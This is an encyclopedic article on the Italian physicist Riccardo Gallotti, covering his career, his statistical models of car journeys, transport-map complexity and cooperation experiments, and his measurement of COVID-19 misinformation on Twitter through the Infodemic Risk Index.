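# Riccardo Gallotti: from statistical physics to research on misinformation and AI persuasion

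## Education, research posts and main collaborators

Riccardo Gallotti is an Italian physicist who heads the Complex Human Behaviour Lab (CHuB) at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, northern Italy. Gallotti's early work dealt with car journeys and public transport. Much of the work since 2020 has dealt with false and misleading content on social media. Gallotti and three co-authors also published a 2025 experiment on how well GPT-4 persuades people in debates. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that learns from text to produce and respond to language.

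Physicists who study commuters or Twitter users usually start from statistical physics, which derives the regular behaviour of a large system from the random behaviour of its many parts. The pressure in a bicycle tyre, for example, holds steady because it depends on an average over an enormous number of molecular collisions, even though single molecules are hard to follow. One driver's trips are also hard to predict, but a few hundred thousand drivers together may show regularities that a simple random model can reproduce. Gallotti's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Physics and Modeling of Human Mobility* (2013), tried to find such a model for Italian cars. The thesis also looked for the "cognitive features" behind people's movements, which was necessary because drivers, unlike molecules, plan and remember, so a regular pattern alone does not prove that the physics of gases applies to traffic.

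The term "complex network" recurs throughout Gallotti's career. It means a set of points with links between them, which researchers study for its overall structure. On a metro map, the stations are the points and the train lines make the links. Anyone can see from the map, without knowing anything about the passengers, that closing the central interchange could split the network in two, while closing a terminus would inconvenience only a few people. The same mathematics applies when the points are social media users and the links are their replies to each other.

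Computational social science is the study of human behaviour through large digital datasets, models and online experiments. For example, a researcher who wants to know when people in a city wake up could send out a questionnaire or look at when a million phones start to move. The phones provide far more data, but it was collected for other purposes, and phone owners may not be typical of the city's population.

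### Parma, Bologna and Zürich

Gallotti comes from Crema, in Lombardy, and trained as a theoretical physicist, according to *Artificial intelligence will help in fighting fake news* (2023), a newspaper interview republished by Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Gallotti took a bachelor's degree in physics at Parma (2002–2005), with an exchange year at Université Joseph Fourier in Grenoble, and then a master's in theoretical physics at Bologna (2005–2009). Gallotti's first paper, *Stiff knots* (2007), was not about people.

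Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Riccardo Gallotti*, a curriculum vitae that stops in about 2023, gives these posts from the doctorate onwards:

| Dates | Post | Project and funder |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2010 – Feb 2013 | PhD student in physics, University of Bologna | Models of car journeys; Spinner 2013 technology-transfer grant (Aug 2010 – Mar 2011) |
| Feb – Jul 2012 | Visiting student, Chair of Computational Social Science, ETH Zürich | None given |
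| Feb – Sep 2013 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of Bologna | None given |
| Oct 2013 – Oct 2015 | Postdoctoral fellow, IPhT, CEA Saclay | Plexmath (EU, Seventh Framework Programme) |
| Nov 2015 – Sep 2016 | Sabbatical | Several international collaborations |
| Sep 2016 – Sep 2018 | Postdoctoral fellow, IFISC, Palma de Mallorca | BigData4ATM (SESAR 2020, the EU's air traffic research programme) |
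| Oct 2018 – Dec 2021 | Researcher, CoMuNe Lab, FBK | Computational Human Behaviour flagship project; Covid-19 Infodemics Observatory (World Health Organization) |
| Since Jan 2022 | Head of CHuB, FBK | inDICEs (EU, Horizon 2020); AI4TRUST (EU, Horizon Europe) |

Gallotti based his doctorate on a database of more than 100 million car trips that the company Octo Telematics had recorded by GPS. He says it covered about 2% of the private vehicles in Italy, with a reading every two kilometres or every 30 seconds. The Spinner grant supported a practical offshoot of this work, software that uses such readings to show traffic in real time.

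Gallotti's main collaborators at Bologna were the physicists Armando Bazzani and Sandro Rambaldi. Bazzani is the first author of their first three joint publications with Gallotti, and Gallotti is the first author of the next four. The earliest, on GPS data from the Florence area, appeared only months into Gallotti's doctorate, so the work on car data must already have been under way. Bazzani and Rambaldi therefore probably brought the research programme to the collaboration. They continued to publish with Gallotti until 2016, three years after Gallotti moved to France. A doctoral student in physics from Bologna later joined Gallotti's lab in Trento.

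Gallotti defended his PhD thesis on 22 February 2013. His CV also lists an AVIS prize for the best PhD thesis, but dates it to 2011, before the defence, so either the year is wrong or the prize was for something else.

Gallotti spent half a year in Zürich before the thesis defence and gave a lecture there on how congestion waves travel along a single lane of traffic. The CV lists no joint paper with the Zürich group, but Gallotti returned in 2022 to lecture in another of its courses, this time on measuring misinformation about COVID-19.

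### Saclay, a year of travel, and Mallorca

IPhT is the theoretical physics institute of the French atomic energy commission, at Saclay near Paris. The Plexmath project there aimed to develop a mathematical framework for multilayer networks, which have several kinds of link. In a city's transport network, for example, buses, trains and metro each form a layer, and passengers move between layers at interchange stations.

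At Bologna, Gallotti had studied the traces of individual drivers. He and Marc Barthelemy, a physicist who works on cities, then studied the transport system that people move through, beginning with public transport in Great Britain. They wrote five articles together between 2014 and 2018, three of which came out after Gallotti had left Saclay. His Bologna collaborators Bazzani and Rambaldi also co-wrote one of the three, a 2016 article presenting a model of human movement. Another, written with the mathematician Mason Porter, was about when transport maps become too complicated for the human brain, and newspapers including *The Guardian* and *Le Monde* covered it.

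Gallotti spent most of the following year travelling and working on several projects at once. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body that assesses research on the global information environment, profiles Gallotti among its scientists. The profile includes an affiliation with the Center for Complex Systems and Brain Sciences in San Martín, Argentina, which is missing from his CV's list of posts. The affiliation probably stems from his work with Dante Chialvo, a scientist at that centre, with whom he published a 2018 study of how ants move.

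In 2015 Gallotti also gave a talk in Buenos Aires on how long people take to decide in game theory experiments. He then published two papers with Jelena Grujić, in 2019 and 2022, on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. His CV lists no post or grant for this work.

At IFISC, an institute for complex systems research in Mallorca, Gallotti studied how air traffic and city transport affect each other. Gallotti's main collaborator there was José Javier Ramasco, and they worked on new sources of data for such questions, including Twitter. In talks from 2017 and 2018, Gallotti used tweets with map coordinates to estimate how many passengers fly between places and which area each airport serves. Gallotti was therefore familiar with Twitter data before the pandemic, but had used it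 to study where people were rather than what they believed.

Judging by his publications, Gallotti's link with Mallorca has lasted longer than his link with Saclay. IFISC's publication list, *Riccardo Gallotti*, includes joint work with Ramasco up to 2023, five years after the post ended. The newest entry, a 2026 manuscript on moderation in the social network Mastodon, has different co-authors, including Beatriz Arregui-García, an IFISC doctoral student who has visited Gallotti's lab.

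### The move to Trento and the turn to misinformation

Gallotti joined Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in October 2018 as a researcher in the CoMuNe Lab, which the physicist Manlio De Domenico led. Their first joint paper (2019) was about the nomination and selection of Nobel laureates. Early in 2020, De Domenico had the idea of tracking misinformation about a virus that, according to FBK, "no one cared about yet". This idea led to the Covid-19 Infodemics Observatory, which brought Gallotti into misinformation research. No other collaborator changed the direction of Gallotti's work so much. The two co-wrote twelve articles from 2019 to 2022 and, with six others, a short book on multilayer networks. De Domenico has since moved to the University of Padua. The joint papers from 2022 may well report work from before the move, so they are weak evidence that the two kept collaborating after it.

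Pier Luigi Sacco, an economist who works on culture, was the third regular author in those years and brought a social scientist's view to a group of physicists. He and Gallotti have written six articles together, five of them with De Domenico. The sixth, on how unequally money reaches streamers on the video platform Twitch, came out in 2023, when Gallotti was already head of a lab. Gallotti's work in the inDICEs project, on the digitalisation of European cultural production, was also close to Sacco's field.

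Gallotti worked with a different group on the GPT-4 experiment, although short news items tend to credit it to him alone. Francesco Salvi, the first author, took a first degree in physics at Bologna and a master's in Robert West's laboratory at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Salvi was also a visiting fellow at FBK before starting a doctorate at Princeton under Manoel Horta Ribeiro. West and Horta Ribeiro are the other two authors. In its press release, Fondazione Bruno Kessler (2025) presented the study as led jointly by EPFL, Princeton and its own Digital Society centre. The foundation's repository entry for Salvi and Gallotti (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, lists roles for the two authors with FBK ties, "investigation" for Salvi and "supervision" for Gallotti.

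Gallotti has also held offices in the field's main association, the Complex Systems Society. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Complex Systems* (2024) announced Gallotti's appointment to the society's council as if it were new, but the CV lists Gallotti as an elected council member from October 2017, so the appointment was more likely a renewal or a return. In the same announcement, Gallotti argued that researchers used to study problems in isolation, without considering the many connections between their parts, and that the study of complex systems corrects this.

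According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's profile page, *Riccardo Gallotti*, Gallotti won a best-talk award at the CompleNet Live conference in 2021, and the journal *Complexity* chose a paper on urban policy by Gallotti, Sacco and De Domenico as its article of the year for 2021. By October 2025 the foundation was also calling Gallotti a "Science Ambassador".

### The Complex Human Behaviour Lab

Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) has used two names for the lab. The official name is "Complex Human Behaviour Lab (CHuB)", which appears in FBK's 2022 organisation chart and in the current one, *Organizzazione 2026* (2026). *Conversations with Machines* (2025), FBK's account of a public talk, instead gives "Computational" as the first word. The confusion clearly comes from the flagship project on which Gallotti worked from 2018 to 2020, which was called "Computational Human Behaviour" and had the same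 acronym. In the 2026 chart, Gallotti still heads CHuB, one of nine units in the Digital Society centre, which is directed by Michela Milano.

The Complex Human Behaviour Lab's *Team* page lists Gallotti, five postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students, along with six visiting doctoral students, four master's students or interns and two external collaborators. The page is not fully up to date. It leaves out Elisa Muratore, a doctoral student at Trento funded by Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Her thesis on detecting coordinated campaigns on social media won an award from the Italian Prime Minister's Office in May 2026, according to *#chub*, the foundation's news feed on the lab.

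At the 2025 talk, Gallotti described the lab as working "side by side with psychologists, sociologists, economists, transport engineers, and AI experts". This description seems to fit the lab's partners better than its staff. At least three of the five postdoctoral researchers are physicists and a fourth is a computer scientist, while the doctoral students are in physics, mathematics and computer engineering. Sociology and communication studies are represented mostly by visitors, from Paris, Copenhagen and elsewhere. Several people come from institutions where Gallotti studied or worked: a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate from Parma, another with one from IFISC, and a visiting student from ETH Zürich.

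The Complex Human Behaviour Lab has four lines of research, most of which go back to Gallotti's earlier posts. Its statistical models of how people travel within and between cities continue his work in Bologna. He began studying cities as multilayer networks of streets and transport at Saclay, and analysing online activity, including the spread of misinformation, with De Domenico. The fourth line covers human cooperation and AI systems that could encourage it in groups of people and machines. It developed from the game theory papers with Grujić, but the main partner is now Bruno Lepri, who heads another FBK unit, the Mobile and Social Computing Lab. The Autonomous Province of Trento funded a project on cooperative AI that Gallotti and Lepri completed in 2025 with Laura Ferrarotti from Lepri's unit and Lucila Alvarez-Zuzek from CHuB.

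## Models of how people move and decide

The GPS boxes that supplied Gallotti's doctoral data recorded each car's position, speed and distance covered, and when the driver switched the engine on or off. The engine signal was especially useful because it separated trips from the stops between them. Mobile phone records gave only the places where people made calls, so researchers had to guess when a journey began and ended.

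In the thesis, Gallotti reported several regularities across drivers. Gallotti found that the daily travel-time budget, the total time a person spends travelling each day, depends on many features of the urban environment, although transport researchers have traditionally put it at about an hour. The lengths of drivers' stops follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in a dataset begin with the digit 1. This happens because the probability of a stop is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so a stop of 10 to 20 minutes is about as likely as one of 100 to 200 minutes.

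Wardrop's principles, a standard assumption in traffic planning, imply that drivers spread themselves over the available routes until nobody can save time by switching. The Italian drivers did not behave this way. Gallotti attributed this to drivers not knowing current traffic conditions and relying on how long a route usually takes.

### Car journeys and Lévy flights

In a Lévy flight, a walker moves at random in steps whose lengths follow a power law. The probability of a step of length r is proportional to r^(−β), with β between 1 and 3. Most steps are short, but a few are so long that they dominate the total distance, and the walker spreads out much faster than in an ordinary random walk.

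Several well-known studies had found this pattern in human travel. Brockmann, Hufnagel and Geisel (2006) followed dollar bills and estimated β at 1.59. González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008) used the phone records of 100,000 people and estimated it at 1.75, with a cutoff that makes trips much beyond 400 km rare. In *A stochastic model of randomly accelerated walkers for human mobility*, Gallotti, Bazzani and colleagues (2016) argued that such fits are weak evidence of how people travel, since quite different processes can produce nearly the same curve. In the preprint, they listed 16 earlier fits to data from phones, taxis, tweets and other sources, with exponents from 0 (no power law) to 4.67.

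Most of the earlier studies treated a trip as an instantaneous jump, because their data recorded places but no reliable travel times. The Italian data recorded both for 128 million trips by 779,000 vehicles in May 2011. The analysis included only trips longer than 1 km and 5 minutes.

Trip durations turned out to have a short tail. The probability of a trip of duration t follows an exponential curve:

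P(t) = (1/t̄) · e^(−t/t̄)

Here t̄ is the average duration, which is 0.30 hours (18 minutes) for the trips in the analysis. The average differs between cities, but the curves for Italy's six largest cities coincide when each duration is divided by its city's average. Very long drives are therefore rare everywhere, so any long tail in the distances would have to come from the speeds.

Longer trips are faster. Average speed starts at 17.9 km/h and rises by 16.7 km/h for each hour of travel, until it levels off at about 55 km/h after two hours. These speeds look low because distance is measured in a straight line from start to finish and travel time includes the search for parking.

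Gallotti and colleagues first tried a model in which speed changes completely at random, like the position of a particle in a liquid. Combined with exponential durations, it gives this curve for long distances:

P(r) ∝ r^(−3/4) · e^(−C√r)

This curve described the distances reasonably well with one adjustable number, C, whereas the usual truncated power law needs three. The distances alone gave no reason to reject the model, but it also implies that average speed grows with the square root of trip duration, and in the data speed grew linearly.

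The final model replaces the random changes with a hierarchy of roads. A driver starts on slow local streets at speed v₀ and may move up to faster layers, each quicker than the last by a fixed amount δv. On layer k the speed is:

v_k = v₀ + k · δv

During the first half of the trip, the driver has a constant chance p per hour of moving up a layer, and during the second half the driver comes back down in the same way. The GPS traces support this model, since the uncongested speed of the roads drivers used rose towards the middle of a trip and then fell. It peaked at 79 km/h on half-hour trips and 106 km/h on 90-minute trips.

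By the midpoint, a driver has made pt/2 upward moves on average. The average speed of the trip is about halfway between the starting speed and the top speed, which gives:

average speed = v₀ + (p · δv / 4) · t

The best fit to the observed speeds had v₀ = 17.9 km/h, p = 2.12 moves per hour and δv = 41.8 km/h. This value of δv is close to the 40 km/h difference between successive common speed limits in Italy, which are 50, 90 and 130 km/h.

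On a one-hour trip, then, the driver makes 1.06 upward moves on average and reaches 17.9 + 1.06 × 41.8 = 62 km/h. The average speed is about 40 km/h, and the trip covers 40 km. The same calculation for shorter trips gives:

| Trip duration | Share of trips that last longer | Average speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 43% | 23 km/h | 6 km |
| 30 minutes | 19% | 29 km/h | 14 km |
| 60 minutes | 4% | 40 km/h | 40 km |

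Doubling the duration from 30 to 60 minutes nearly triples the distance. If everyone stayed at 17.9 km/h, a 40 km trip would take over two hours, and only about 0.06% of trips last that long. The faster roads make 40 km trips around 60 times more common, so Lévy flights aren't needed to explain them.

Trips of equal duration also differ from each other, because the number of upward moves k is random. It follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events:

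P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!, with λ = pt/2

In the one-hour example, about 35% of drivers never leave the slowest layer and cover 18 km, while 19% move up twice and cover 60 km. Gallotti and colleagues smoothed this formula so that speed could also take values in between, and then added up the trips of every duration that cover a given distance r:

P(r) = ∫ P(t) · P(speed = r/t, given t) · (1/t) dt

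For large distances r, the distribution again falls roughly as e^(−C√r), which is slower than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power law. Distance grows with the square of duration, so a trip covering four times the distance takes only about twice as long.

The best evidence for the model is that it closely predicted the distribution of distances using parameters that came from durations and speeds. The usual truncated power law also fitted those distances, with an exponent of 1.67, close to the value from American phone records. So a researcher with only the distances could easily have concluded that Italian drivers make Lévy flights.

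The model is a simplification. Its fitted parameters imply that speed rises by about 22 km/h for each additional hour of travel, whereas the researchers directly measured a rise of 16.7 km/h. It also predicts too many very fast trips among those lasting two or three hours. In the preprint, the researchers report a similar rise in speed for public transport in Great Britain, but they calculated it from timetables and assumed equal demand between all places, rather than using data on real passengers. The case against Lévy flights is therefore strong for Italian cars but weaker for travel in general.

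The model also covers only how far people travel, not where they go or how often they return. Lévy flights are still used for such questions. *Modeling Human Spatial Mobility Patterns with the Lévy Flight Cluster Model* (2025) still cites the phone data as evidence of power laws, but notes that random walks alone cannot explain why people discover new places at an uneven rate.

### How difficult a transport map is to read

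Faster layers help travellers only if travellers can find their way between layers. Gallotti, Porter and Barthelemy (2015) tried to measure how hard this is in *Information measures and cognitive limits in multilayer navigation*, the preprint of the 2016 *Science Advances* article "Lost in transportation".

They assumed that a person with a map looks for the route with the fewest changes, even if another is faster. In New York, for example, the simplest route from 125th Street on line 5 to 121st Street on line J has one change, while the fastest has three. At each change the traveller must pick the right line and ignore the others. The information needed for the whole trip is:

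S = log₂ [k_s · (k₁ − 1) · (k₂ − 1) · …]

Here k_s is the number of lines that connect with the starting line, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the same counts for the lines in between. The subtraction removes the line the traveller has just left. The result is in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal options. If the starting line connects with 8 others and the middle line with 9, a trip with two changes involves 8 × (9 − 1) = 64 possibilities, or 6 bits.

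The proposed limit is based partly on the psychological finding that people can hold about four objects in visual working memory, enough for a starting point, a destination and two changes. Gallotti and colleagues therefore calculated S for two-change trips in the world's 15 largest metro networks. They took the highest value, about 8.1 bits in New York, as the limit of what people can manage unaided. In a regular grid network, this limit corresponds to a map with roughly 250 connections between lines.

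This limit is based on the assumption that the hardest two-change trip in New York is about as much as a person can handle, not on measurements of actual passengers. Eye-tracking studies offer some support, since people followed the lines on maps of Stuttgart and Hong Kong but searched the Paris map almost at random. The Paris map has only 162 connections, though, so the difficulty may begin well below 250. The preprint acknowledges this and treats the figure as an upper bound. Its comparison with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 stable relationships that one person can supposedly maintain, is much weaker support, because two limits can be similar by coincidence.

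Adding buses takes most trips past the limit in all three cities for which the researchers had combined data:

| City | Connections without buses | Connections with buses | Trips within 8.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 162 | 8,461 | 15.6% |
| Paris (with light rail and trams) | 162 | 4,292 | 10.7% |
| Tokyo | 56 | 1,831 | 16.6% |

Buses reduce the number of changes on some trips, but they add so many alternatives at each change that the total information rises. The conclusion does not depend on the exact limit of 8.1 bits, since a somewhat different limit would give almost the same percentages, but it does depend on which trips are counted. The calculation gives a commuter's familiar route no more weight than an improbable trip between two distant bus lines. Commuters rarely need a map, so the percentages describe the network as it would appear to a stranger. *Multimodal urban mobility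 and multilayer transport networks* (2021), a review of the field, repeats the 8-bit figure as an "identified cognitive limit", which is more than the evidence supports.

### Response times and cooperation

Gallotti also used random walks to model decisions. Some psychologists had argued, partly because cooperative choices tended to be quicker, that people cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they have time to think. In *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, Gallotti and Grujić (2019) objected that a quick choice is not necessarily intuitive. A player who wanted to cooperate before the round began could have the same average response time as one who quickly worked out that cooperation would pay.

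The study reused data from two prisoner's dilemma experiments. In the larger one, held in Madrid in 2009, 169 students were placed on a virtual grid and played 165 rounds. In each round, a student chose either to cooperate with all eight neighbours or to betray them all. For each neighbour, the student earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for betraying a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The neighbours stayed the same in the first and third phases and changed every round in the second. In the smaller experiment, held in Brussels in 2015, participants played 100 rounds in fixed pairs. The paper gives the number of participants as 16 in one place and 18 in another.

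Gallotti and Grujić described each choice with the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options. It treats the evidence in a person's mind as a point x that wanders between two barriers, one at 0 for betrayal and one at a for cooperation:

dx = v · dt + random noise, starting from x = z · a

The starting point z represents intuition, with values above 0.5 leaning towards cooperation. The drift v represents deliberation, because it pushes the point steadily towards one barrier. The distance a between the barriers represents caution, since a wider gap requires more evidence. A fourth parameter covers the time needed to see the screen and click. Each combination of parameters produces a different pattern of response times for the two choices, so researchers with enough data can estimate each parameter separately.

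In the first round of both experiments, the drift was close to zero and about 60% of players cooperated. Without drift, the probability of reaching the upper barrier equals the starting point, so z was also about 0.6. Players had no experience to reason from and leaned towards cooperation. Cooperation then fell to about 20% on the Madrid grid and became almost universal among the Brussels pairs. Gallotti and Grujić found that the drift explained most of the change. When a has its initial value of 5, the expected share of cooperators is about 1/(1 + e^(−5v)), so a drift of −0.28 would lower it to 20%.

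They also estimated how much of the departure from a 50:50 choice came from deliberation. The share began at about half and passed 80% by round 20 in Madrid and round 50 in Brussels. In Madrid, the initial leaning towards cooperation returned after each pause between phases, which they took as a sign of natural optimism about other people. But a calculating player might also try cooperating again with new neighbours. The payoffs were also unusually favourable to cooperators, because anyone facing a traitor earned nothing whether they cooperated or not.

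In *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Lenaerts and colleagues, including Gallotti and Grujić, studied individual players rather than groups. They used the Madrid data and two other sets of experiments, one with pairs and one with four neighbours per player. They assigned each player an angle based on the first 20 rounds. It was near 0° for players who almost always betrayed, near 90° for those who almost always cooperated, and around 45° for those who responded to what others did.

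The angle rose with the drift in every experiment, with a correlation between 0.69 and 0.85 except in the one with fixed pairs, where it was 0.29. Players at both extremes had a strong drift towards their preferred choice, while those in the middle had almost none. Montero-Porras and colleagues concluded that speed separates people who act unconditionally from people who react to others, but not cooperators from traitors. Part of this correlation was bound to appear, because the drift is estimated from the choices as well as the response times. Someone who always betrays will get a strongly negative drift almost regardless of speed. The results for intuition were much less consistent. The starting point rose with the angle in shuffled pairs, fell with it on the Madrid grid and had no clear relation to it in the four-neighbour games.

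Both studies described decisions after the fact. In *Predicting human cooperation* (2024), the preprint behind the project that Gallotti and Bruno Lepri completed in 2025, Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues tried to predict decisions. They made the four parameters in each round depend on what players had experienced in earlier rounds, fitted this relationship to one part of a grid experiment, probably the Madrid one again, and tested it on data not used in the fitting. The predicted response times explained more than 75% of the variation in every test round, about as much as when the parameters were fitted to each round afterwards.

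However, the predicted starting points differed substantially from the fitted ones, even though both versions matched the data. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues point out that different combinations of parameters can describe the same decisions. This is also a problem for the 2019 study, because its account of intuition depends on taking the starting point literally.

They then used the model to simulate conditions that the original players had not faced. FBK's *What a Brain-Simulating Model Revealed About the Hidden Rules of Human Cooperation* (2025) reported four results:

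- Simulated players cooperated slightly more among traitors and less among cooperators.
- Moving a player to a new group raised cooperation for a while.
- Punishing betrayal worked slightly better than rewarding cooperation.
- Time pressure increased cooperation, especially in early rounds.

These are predictions, but the article's headings make them sound like findings about people. "The Stick is Mightier Than the Carrot", for example, describes a difference that the researchers themselves call slight. The first result also conflicts with the Brussels experiment, where pairs who met cooperation went on to cooperate. A model based on a game in which cooperation collapsed may not apply to one in which it succeeds. FBK presents the time-pressure result as support for the idea that people cooperate by instinct, but Gallotti and Grujić had noted that a well-known experiment on this effect failed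 to replicate across 21 new experiments. The simulation cannot settle that dispute, and an experiment with real players under time pressure would be a better test.

### What tracking data cannot show

The decision studies used data from experiments designed to study cooperation. But phone companies keep call records for billing, and people who use their phones less have less complete records, according to *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024).

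Gallotti, Maniscalco and colleagues (2024), in *Distorted insights from human mobility data*, tested how much the choice of data source matters. They compared seven sources covering more than 500 million people in 145 countries, including Google, Facebook, mobile phones, censuses and the Italian car boxes. The sources gave widely different results for the same country. Facebook's data had travellers on 926 links between Italian provinces, while the census had them on 4,019. The differences between sources were larger than the changes in movement during the 2020 lockdowns in Italy and the United States.

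Much of the disagreement comes from how the data are processed. To protect privacy, Google removes flows of fewer than 100 users a week, and Facebook also drops small flows. This affects long trips most, because fewer people make the same long trip. SafeGraph, a company that collects location data from phone apps, records every visit as a trip from home, so someone who goes from a shop to a restaurant appears to have made two trips from home.

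Gallotti and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by simulating the same epidemic on different versions of the data. In the United States, data from the company Cuebiq produced two peaks, while SafeGraph and census data produced identical curves with a different shape. As the researchers removed small flows from the Cuebiq data step by step, the distribution of trip distances hardly changed, but the simulated American epidemic came later and later. A model that gets trip lengths right, as the accelerated-walker model does, can therefore still predict the spread of a disease poorly.

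The car boxes have different weaknesses. They locate a car to within about 10 metres and record its speed and stops, but they miss every journey by train, bicycle or foot and do not record why anyone travelled. Researchers guessed each driver's home city from where the car spent most of its parking time. Few research groups have access to the raw data, which makes independent checks difficult.

Gallotti and colleagues recommend comparing several datasets before drawing general conclusions. In the same article, they cite the 2016 car study as evidence that one physical process shapes individual trips everywhere, but note that this evidence comes from a single dataset. By their own standard, the claim needs to be tested on detailed GPS data from other countries.

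More data of the same kind would not remove every bias. In a study of ten cities announced by NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara looked at how much data each person produces. Someone whose phone reports a location constantly can count for far more than someone whose phone reports it twice a day, even though both are in the dataset. In *One rule does not fit all*, Napoli, Karsai and Moro (2026) raise a similar concern about the models. They tested a widely used model, in which people alternate between exploring new places and returning to familiar ones, on individuals instead of whole populations. Such a model can match the population well and still describe some groups less accurately than others. Gallotti's car model has passed its tests on national and city totals, but those tests don't show how well it describes any particular group of drivers.

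## Measuring misinformation on social media, and the AI4TRUST project

The COVID-19 Infodemics Observatory, which brought Gallotti into misinformation research, was a public website and database that Manlio De Domenico's CoMuNe Lab used to track tweets about the pandemic. An infodemic is the large amount of information, both reliable and unreliable, that accompanies an epidemic. Some of it is misinformation, which is false or misleading content. Researchers call misinformation disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

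According to the CV on FBK's website, the World Health Organization funded the Observatory from June to December 2020. Newspapers including *The Washington Post* and *El País* had covered its first results in March. Gallotti and four co-authors submitted the main article on the data in April, also before the grant, and received no specific funding for it. Gallotti, the first author, analysed the data with two colleagues.

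### From tweets to a risk index

For *Assessing the risks of “infodemics” in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, Gallotti, Valle and colleagues (2020) recorded public tweets containing any of seven terms, such as "coronavirus", "covid19" and "#Wuhan". Between 22 January and 10 March 2020 they collected 112.6 million messages in 64 languages. Twitter gave researchers at most 1% of its traffic, and tweets about the virus passed that limit in late February, so the collection is missing about 49 million messages.

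It also lacks tweets about the epidemic that used none of the seven terms. Gallotti and colleagues checked 500 random Italian tweets from 24 February by hand and found that the seven terms caught between 40% and 59% of the relevant ones, depending on how strictly they defined the subject.

Nobody can fact-check millions of posts by hand, so the researchers rated websites instead. They merged nine existing lists of news sites into one:

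| Rating | Types of site | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Science, mainstream media | 1,434 |
| Unreliable | Satire, clickbait, partisan politics, fake news or hoaxes, conspiracy theories and junk science | 2,264 |
| Unknown | Sites with mixed content, such as YouTube, and link shorteners | 194 |

When two lists disagreed about a site, the researchers kept the more damaging label. The largest list came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which they acknowledge is not the work of scientific or media experts. The merged list covered about half of the 20.7 million links in the tweets.

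Each tweet gets the reliability rating of the site it links to, which is a crude substitute for checking whether the tweet is true. This method misclassifies accurate reports on partisan sites and false claims in national newspapers. It also counts someone who links to a conspiracy site to mock it as spreading its content, and it leaves out tweets without links.

The Infodemic Risk Index (IRI) then weights each rated tweet by its potential audience:

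IRI = Σ K · (1 − r) / Σ K

Both sums run over all the rated tweets from one place and period. K is the number of followers of the account that posted the tweet, and r is 1 for a reliable source and 0 for an unreliable one. The index is therefore the share of potential views that go to unreliable sources. Here is an example with three invented accounts:

| Account | Followers | Reliable links | Unreliable links | Potential views | Of these, unreliable |
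|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15,000 | 1 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Bruno | 500 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carla | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 | 20,000 | 3,000 |

Three of the five tweets link to unreliable sites, but the index is only 3,000 / 20,000 = 0.15, because Anna has by far the most followers. If Anna had shared a hoax, the index would be 18,000 / 20,000 = 0.90. *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2026), a study that reuses the Observatory's data, therefore also uses the plain share of unreliable tweets (60% here) and a version of the index that counts retweets, replies and quotes instead of followers.

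In the real data, verified accounts (those whose identity Twitter had confirmed) had 182,000 followers on average, while other accounts had 957. A tweet from an average verified account thus had as much weight as 190 tweets from average unverified accounts.

The formula assumes that every follower sees every tweet. This is unrealistic, but it doesn't affect the index if all accounts reach the same fraction of their followers, because the fraction cancels out. To test the assumption, Gallotti and colleagues compared the index with the version that counts reactions. One version accounted for 61% of the variation in the other across the 142 countries and territories with at least 1,000 tweets, but only 39% across all 248. The researchers call the two versions "highly similar", which seems too strong.

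### Before and after the first local cases

The index averaged 0.28 on days when a country had no confirmed cases. It dropped when the country reported its first case and again at about the tenth. Countries with more cases also tended to have a lower index (rank correlation −0.42, excluding China as an exceptional case).

The index fell steeply in Italy, from 30% to 5% "in a short time", according to De Domenico in FBK's press release *The infodemic wave was faster than the epidemic wave* (2020). It also fell substantially in South Korea and Japan, but stayed relatively high in Iran, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. National income did not explain the differences. Germany and Russia, for example, had high values, while Thailand and the Philippines had much lower ones.

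To find out what had changed in Italy, the researchers compared what users shared before and after 21 February, when the country registered its first domestic infection. The figures below come from their counts of Italian-language users in Italy:

| Sources shared | Returning users, before | Same users, after | New users, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unreliable | 690 (21%) | 322 (10%) | 1,478 (12%) |
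| Both kinds | 884 (26%) | 1,409 (42%) | 1,014 (8%) |
| Only reliable | 1,771 (53%) | 1,614 (48%) | 10,172 (80%) |

Gallotti and colleagues credited both growing critical awareness among people who had shared only unreliable news and the arrival of new users. The second explanation looks stronger. Fewer returning users shared only unreliable sources, but slightly fewer shared only reliable ones too. New users outnumbered returning users almost four to one, and most new users shared nothing unreliable.

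Verified accounts also began to dominate what Italians saw in those days, and Google searches for two well-known virologists surged. Because so much happened at once, the data can't be used to separate the causes. De Domenico said in the press release, "We measured the phenomenon, the explanation can only be assumed".

The article described the early waves of unreliable news as a serious threat to public health, although the researchers didn't measure what readers believed or did. The index also doesn't represent whole populations. About 65% of Twitter users were men and 58% were aged 18 to 34, and most of the sources on the merged list were in English. Gallotti and colleagues discuss these biases at length, but readers can easily forget them when looking at a map that colours in entire countries.

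*Modeling infodemics on a global scale*, a study of 30 countries by other researchers, cautions that adapting epidemic management methods might not be enough to manage an infodemic.

### Who shares unreliable news, and when

The index describes a whole country on a given day. To study individual people's habits, Gallotti used entropy, a measure of how varied or unpredictable a sequence is. He had applied it to the movements of car drivers in 2013. *Decoding the News Media Habits of Disinformation Spreaders* (Bertani, Mazzeo and Gallotti, 2024) applied it to the websites that people share.

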